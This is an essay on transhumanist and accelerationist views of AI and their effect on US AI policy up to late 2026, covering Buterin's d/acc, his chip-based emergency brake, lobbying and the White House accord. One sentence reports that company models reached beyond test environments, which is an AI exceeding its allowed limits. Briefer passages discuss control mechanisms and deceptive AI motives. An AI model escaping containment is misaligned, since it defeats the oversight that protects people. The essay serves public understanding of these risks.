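In practice, disagreement about the probability of catastrophe probably divides transhumanists the most. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin told Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, that people should hurry to develop AI if the risk was one in 1,000, but that hurrying would be completely crazy if it was one in two. Both put the risk at around 10 per cent, which Wiblin called almost the most inconvenient number possible. Buterin compared the situation to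 Covid, saying that everyone would have agreed to close everything if the disease had killed 45 per cent of the people it infected, and that nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu.

These numbers reflect a disagreement about what an AI will value if nobody succeeds in choosing its values. Optimists point out that today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and so pick up human ideas of kindness and fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a con man also knows what kindness is. They think training rewards behaviour but leaves the motives behind it largely to chance, and that nearly all possible motives include no concern for people or for anything people would enjoy. A supporter of succession such as Richard Sutton may accept that humans will lose control and still not want to slow down, because he expects the machines to be worthy heirs. If he came to believe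 they would care only about something like paperclips, his own hopes for the cosmos would give him a reason to join the campaign for a pause.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin is the best-known person to look for a position between the two camps. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a 10,000-word essay that Fortune describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delays are very harmful. He complains that medical ethicists treat 20 deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that a profit-maximising market will not find the right direction by itself.

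Buterin drew the disagreement as a cartoon. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing a traveller along a road that leads to a sunny castle, so the traveller should run. In his own version the bear remains, but the road forks and the other branch leads to a dark castle under a thunderstorm, so the traveller can die either by standing still or by taking the wrong branch.

The essay's evidence is mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after engineers, companies and governments who were worried about the climate worked on them for decades. Buterin concludes that "intentional action", not the techno-capital machine that Andreessen admires, solved these problems.

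Buterin calls his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" comes from differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, which Bostrom recommended in the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. Buterin divides defensive technology into four classes.

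| Class | What it protects | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Supplies and communications during a war or disaster | Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped to keep Ukraine online |
| Biological defence | People, from infection | Cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of any airborne virus |
| Cyber defence | Computers and money, from people everyone would recognise as attackers | A cryptographic proof that someone is a citizen of a country, without revealing which citizen |
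| Information defence | Public debate, where people disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes on X, which displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve of |

Vitalik Buterin expects good defences to protect freedom as well as lives. People who are easy to attack need a powerful protector, who may then rule them. Mountains helped the Swiss defend themselves and remain a democracy. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) reduces d/acc to two preferences: defence over offence, and tools that a small group can use over tools that need a large one. These preferences can conflict, because some defensive tools need a large group. A household can run an air filter, but a leading AI model that finds software flaws before criminals do needs a very large company.

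D/acc is also openly transhumanist. Buterin doubts that people using tools with their hands could compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, and he fears that even a friendly superintelligence would keep humans as pets. He would therefore start with AI that works as a tool, like a picture editor in which the artist and the machine take turns, then move to brain implants and eventually to minds that are part human and part machine. He describes uploading as the ultimate physical defence, because an uploaded person can make backups. A day of talks on d/acc in November 2024, which Buterin introduced with *The d/acc Vision*, covered longevity and brain technology alongside computer security.

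The essay pleased both camps. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that Andreessen and a popular account warning of extinction from AI had both reposted with approval. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised it for combining ideas that people often think conflict. Soares and Tallinn had both commented on a draft. Both camps may have liked the essay partly because in 2023 Buterin proposed no specific way to slow anything down, so neither had to give up much.

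### A brake for emergencies

Buterin (2025) filled that gap in January 2025. In *d/acc*, he said that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who worry about AI safety. They accepted that the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years. But they argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up the good technologies will not be enough, and governments will have to slow down the dangerous ones.

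Buterin's preferred rule is legal liability. People harmed by an AI could sue its users or, if the users couldn't pay, the companies that run or develop it. He favors this because customers who might be sued will want an AI that does what it is told. He also suggests making companies liable if an AI breaks into their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every company a strong reason to secure its computers, but it would also make the victim of a break-in pay for the harm the intruder caused.

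If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency work on safety could be worth a hundred years of complacency. A training run that takes three months on all of a company's chips would take two and a half years on a tenth of them and 25 years on a hundredth.

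Buterin's proposed brake would be a small trusted chip inside every new piece of industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. Because the same signatures would work for every machine, nobody could keep one data centre on while switching the others off. Buterin chose this design partly because he thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and ordinary safety laws usually exempt them. Consumer computers would not need signatures.

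Switching off every industrial machine would stop training, but it would also cut off hospitals and companies that rent AI from a data centre. That would make the shutdown much harsher while it lasted than a treaty that leaves existing models running. Because the same signature works for every machine, the authorities could not switch them back on in stages, so the end of the shutdown would bring the sudden jump in computing power that critics of a pause warn about.

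Buterin calls both liability and the brake stopgaps. He thinks laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today, so the time gained is useful only if people use it to build defences.

### Can defence keep up, and who holds the switch?

People who fear AI doubt that defence can win. Buterin observes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. But a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to build the next version. Britain could pass a clean air act after the London smog of 1952 because most Londoners had survived it. Defenders also have to guard every weakness, while an attacker needs to find only one.

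Under his approach, cleaner air could help stop an epidemic even if nobody knew in advance which virus was coming. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect four others, and filters in most buildings halve that to two. If 60 per cent of people then avoid infection by wearing masks when a detector finds the virus, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones and the epidemic dies out. The approach is weaker against a hostile superintelligence, which, unlike a virus, could study the filters and look for a route they do not cover, such as the water supply.

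Buterin told Wiblin that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal, because other fields can make up for it. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he thinks it is unclear whether war overall favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. Nuclear weapons are a large exception, and secure computers will not protect anyone from a plague. Wiblin also suspects that merging with AI is a vain hope. D/acc therefore seems a good plan against criminals, terrorists and moderately capable AI systems, but a weak one against superintelligence unless something else delays its arrival.

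People who fear the state object to slowing AI down. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that technology should be the first line of defence because it leaves people more choice. It calls policy "a double-edged sword", fit only for serious problems that technology cannot solve. Buterin shares much of this worry about the state. In 2023 he warned that, just as a company can serve 100 million customers with 500 employees, 500 officials with AI might one day control a whole country.

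His design avoids the worst form of the danger. The three bodies could not keep AI for themselves or license it to their friends, because they could only let all the machines run or none of them. Their weekly yes or no would also be a single bit of control, so it might even meet Verdon's standard for central rules.

Each body would still have a great deal of power, because the hardware needs all three signatures. Any one of them could shut down the world's AI industry by refusing to sign, and could threaten to do so during an unrelated quarrel. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body had a 2 per cent chance in a given year of failing to sign because of a hack or a dispute, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown that year would be about 6 per cent. Requiring only two signatures would make such shutdowns rarer but would also make it harder to shut the hardware down in a real emergency.

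A simple delay may be easier for the public to accept than an authority that decides who can have powerful AI. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. They were mostly his own followers and had no third option, so the polls are weak evidence of how many people want a delay. But the results suggest that many technology enthusiasts fear a monopoly more than a delay.

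### Longer lives and better minds without superintelligence

A transhumanist who supports a delay needs another way to pursue longer life in the meantime. Narrow medical AI is the easiest to reconcile with a pause, since systems like AlphaFold need little computing power. Buterin wondered in 2023 whether governments might ban extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical work, and require developers to publish the models that remained legal. He also thinks work on defence and longevity overlaps. Some researchers suspect viruses lingering in the body contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and if they are right, preparing for the next pandemic could also help people age more slowly.

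Yudkowsky now favours a more ambitious route, which is to make humans more intelligent. He thinks the problem of making superintelligence safe may be too hard for people as they are, so a ban should last until cleverer people can work on it. Gene therapy for adults would be the quickest method, but he admits that it is unlikely to work. Choosing among embryos is already possible, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of several would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points on average. A child born in 2027 would not be doing research until about 2050, and governments would find a ban lasting decades the hardest kind to enforce.

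Another objection, which Yudkowsky himself raised in 1998, is that enhanced humans would simply build AI. Some would surely want to, and they would be better at it. His argument now depends on their also being better at recognizing unsafe designs. That is plausible but far from certain, since he was an exceptionally clever teenager and still proposed releasing a self-improving AI on the open internet.

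## Has the movement changed AI policy?

After January 2025, American federal policy moved a long way towards what effective accelerationists wanted, but there is little evidence that they caused the change. Technology companies and investors lobbied for the same things, politicians in both parties feared losing to China, and Donald Trump had campaigned on scrapping the previous government's AI rules. By the end of 2026, voters and several states were pushing the other way.

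In the interview that Hsu published in July 2026, Verdon said, "And we won, right? At least for now." He reasoned that policy follows the most common opinions, and that e/acc had prevented over-regulation by giving people a second view to hold. He called the Trump administration's AI policy good because it leaned towards deregulation, though he thought policy might already be shifting back towards regulation.

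Officials had heard of the movement. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", which she took to mean moving fast and breaking things. But officials' awareness of the movement does not mean they acted on its ideas.

### From social media to Washington

The Washington group closest to e/acc is Alliance for the Future, a non-profit that opened in 2024 to "oppose the escalating panic around AI". Verdon is one of its three board members, according to its *About Us* page. The page names two fellows and a former executive director but no current director, so the group is probably small.

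Investors who adopted the e/acc label had far more to offer politicians. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, left to become a senior White House adviser on AI, and David Sacks, another venture capitalist, took charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy. Krishnan and Sacks both favoured light regulation, but so do many venture capitalists, regardless of their views on the future of intelligence.

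Andreessen's influence as an accelerationist is hard to separate from his influence as an investor. His firm also backed Fairshake, a political group for the crypto industry that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of ordinary money, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Crypto investors won over much of the same government in the same years without a theory about thermodynamics like e/acc's. With money and a sympathetic president, AI companies could probably have done as well even if e/acc had never existed.

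### The veto in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules and a disaster followed. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten credits that idea to a progressive non-profit that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely.

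Alliance for the Future campaigned against the bill, telling supporters that it would create an agency with "police powers" that could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* called these claims false. An early version of the bill proposed a new state office, and developers who lied in certain declarations could have faced perjury charges, but nobody would have gone to prison for doing research.

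Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than their use, so it might miss a small but dangerous model and give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* says that Andreessen Horowitz "masterminded" a misleading campaign against it, with help from Ron Conway, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic who is influential among Democrats.

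Industry lobbying explains the veto much better than party politics, since Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats and California depends on taxes from technology companies and their staff. The e/acc group added some vocal support to a campaign that far richer organisations were already running. Elon Musk, whom Verdon later praised for preaching e/acc, supported the bill.

### Trump's order and the action plan

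In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new one that made American "global AI dominance" the goal. In July 2025 the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, which recommended fewer rules, faster permits for data centres and more open models.

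Verdon would welcome all three, but the simplest explanation for the repeal is that Trump's party had promised it. The Republican platform of July 2024 said that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Competition with China explains much of the plan, as its title suggests. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, apparently at a much lower cost.

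Established companies had also been lobbying Congress. In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, said that requiring licences for the most advanced models would be "the wrong path".

The plan also had aims other than accelerating AI. It called for government tests of whether advanced models threaten national security, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tighter enforcement of chip export controls.

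### The attempts to override state laws

With few federal rules left, companies turned their attention to state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It wanted a federal law that overrides state ones, known as pre-emption, and estimated that this would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

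The White House and some members of Congress tried repeatedly to restrain the states. The table draws on that report and two 2026 Broadband Breakfast reports, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* and *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*.

| When | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | The House passes a ten-year moratorium | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
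| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Colorado replaces its AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, after lawsuits from the department and Musk's company xAI |
| February 2026 | The White House tells Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's AI safety bill is "unfixable" | The bill dies in the state Senate |
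| June 2026 | A House draft proposes a three-year freeze | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sign a letter against it |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission asks for comments on its theory that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's | No court has ruled on the theory by late November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding certain duties for developers of the largest models | Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, starts rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

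The pressure worked in Colorado and Utah, but Congress had passed no general override by the start of December 2026. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, still beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary four months after the White House letter, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to want one national rulebook. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group, told a debate in December that conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses. E/acc's principles support pre-emption less clearly. In the *Notes*, its founders hoped for many small governments that would compete by trying different rules. Fiefia made much the same argument for the states at that debate, calling them "laboratories of democracy". An accelerationist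 can answer that a company selling to the whole country has to obey the strictest state, so fifty experiments can mean more control than one light federal law. That is a fair point, but it requires accepting a central authority to get fewer rules.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on US elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, the investor who had introduced Verdon to his podcast audience. The PAC raised $50.1 million in 2025 and later put its total at more than $125 million, according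 to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). A sister organisation, Build American AI, runs advertisements on AI policy and does not have to reveal its donors.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group's leaders say rapid development and light regulation matter for economic security and the race against China, and that they want a national framework that "creates American jobs". They do not talk about the cosmos. Andreessen and Lonsdale have ties to e/acc, but Brockman and Perplexity have an obvious stake in how AI is regulated, regardless of the movement.

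Its best-known victory came in June 2026, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network had spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and gets money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. The spending against Bores may have contributed to his defeat, but candidates lose for many reasons, and Public First spent more.

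In the November elections, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Some of the network's boldest bets also failed. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. In Florida it spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

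Win rates could still understate its influence, since a politician who fears an expensive attack may never propose a law, and nobody can count unwritten bills. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports regulation, described this deterrent effect when the group launched. "Lawmakers just have to know there's US$100m waiting," he said, in a report carried by Newstalk ZB.

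But the Bores race provoked a backlash. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and Conway said he would not give again. Safety campaigners had begun far behind, but their group Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed that anyone who trains or deploys an advanced model should have four layers of protection:

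1. Controls that monitor what the model can do and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

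The accord created no new law, as Verdon had asked in the interview. But it also includes an outside audit, which safety campaigners had wanted, and a statement that governments may one day need to turn its promises into law, neither of which came from e/acc. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. AI had also become unpopular, and Trump signed the accord five weeks before an election. Industries have long made such promises to avoid regulation. Hollywood's studios, for example, adopted a moral code for films in 1930, largely to keep government censors away.

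### The laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed a milder successor to SB 1047, also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, that December. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that she first lowered the fines, gave companies longer to disclose incidents and removed a clause about models whose actions would be crimes if a person took them. The article also describes lobbying by the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes universities. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, although the industry's trade group had asked him to veto it.

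The European Union has gone further. It agreed its AI Act in December 2023, when e/acc was at its most fashionable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. American companies have to comply to sell their models in Europe.

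These laws count against Verdon's claim of victory if winning means no regulation, but he has won everywhere if it means no pause, because none of them limits how powerful a model may be. However, no major government was close to imposing a pause in 2023 either, so e/acc can hardly take credit for preventing one. In 2026, the most prominent people to ask for a slower pace were the heads of the laboratories that e/acc wanted to free from regulation.

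### What voters think

American public opinion has not moved towards Verdon's views. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The question combined AI with data centres, so that figure also includes people angry about a data centre near their home. A Heatmap News poll cited by The American Prospect (2026) found that Americans opposed data centres by 71 per cent to 21.

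Disliking AI is different from wanting it slowed, and few pollsters have asked about speed directly. Gallup did in spring 2025, surveying about 3,100 American adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Gallup did not mention the possible harms of delay, such as later cures or a Chinese lead, and some people might have answered differently if it had. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, got its figure of 64 per cent from a survey of 2,000 adults by combining people who wanted to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe with people who never wanted it built.

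These polls cast doubt on Verdon's explanation of his own success. If policy followed the most common opinion, the United States would have had strict AI rules in 2025. Instead, it had an accelerationist policy that most people did not support. This suggests that donors, party loyalty and fear of China influenced policy more than the battle for "real estate in people's minds" that Verdon describes.

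Public opinion may now be starting to influence AI policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The Democratic gains were not all about AI, since the party out of power usually gains in midterm elections. A new law would also need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Accelerationists can therefore keep much of what they have at federal level if Congress fails to act.

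### Growth, security and jobs

Transhumanist reasons are almost absent from the main policy documents. Trump's order of January 2025 gives its aims as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It does not mention much longer lives, though "flourishing" could include them. The action plan mentions new drugs, and it says AI should complement people's work, not replace it, which is nearly the opposite of wanting machines to take over. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would never replace human beings.

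The White House's statement on the accord came a little closer to transhumanist ideas. It said that advanced systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and would let Americans achieve things in science and medicine that had been impossible, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Transhumanists would agree, but so would other people who hope for medical advances.

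At least one official had transhumanist interests. Jim O'Neill, who once ran a foundation for research on ageing and took an interest in e/acc in its early days, became deputy health secretary in June 2025. That job gave him some say over medical research but none over the training of advanced AI.

An investor who hoped to live for centuries would still talk to a senator about jobs in the senator's state, so the documents cannot rule out transhumanist motives among the people who lobbied for them. But they do show that nobody needed to win an argument about transhumanism to get these policies. AI's opponents mention transhumanism more often. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, for example, has had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, who warns his audience against transhumanism.
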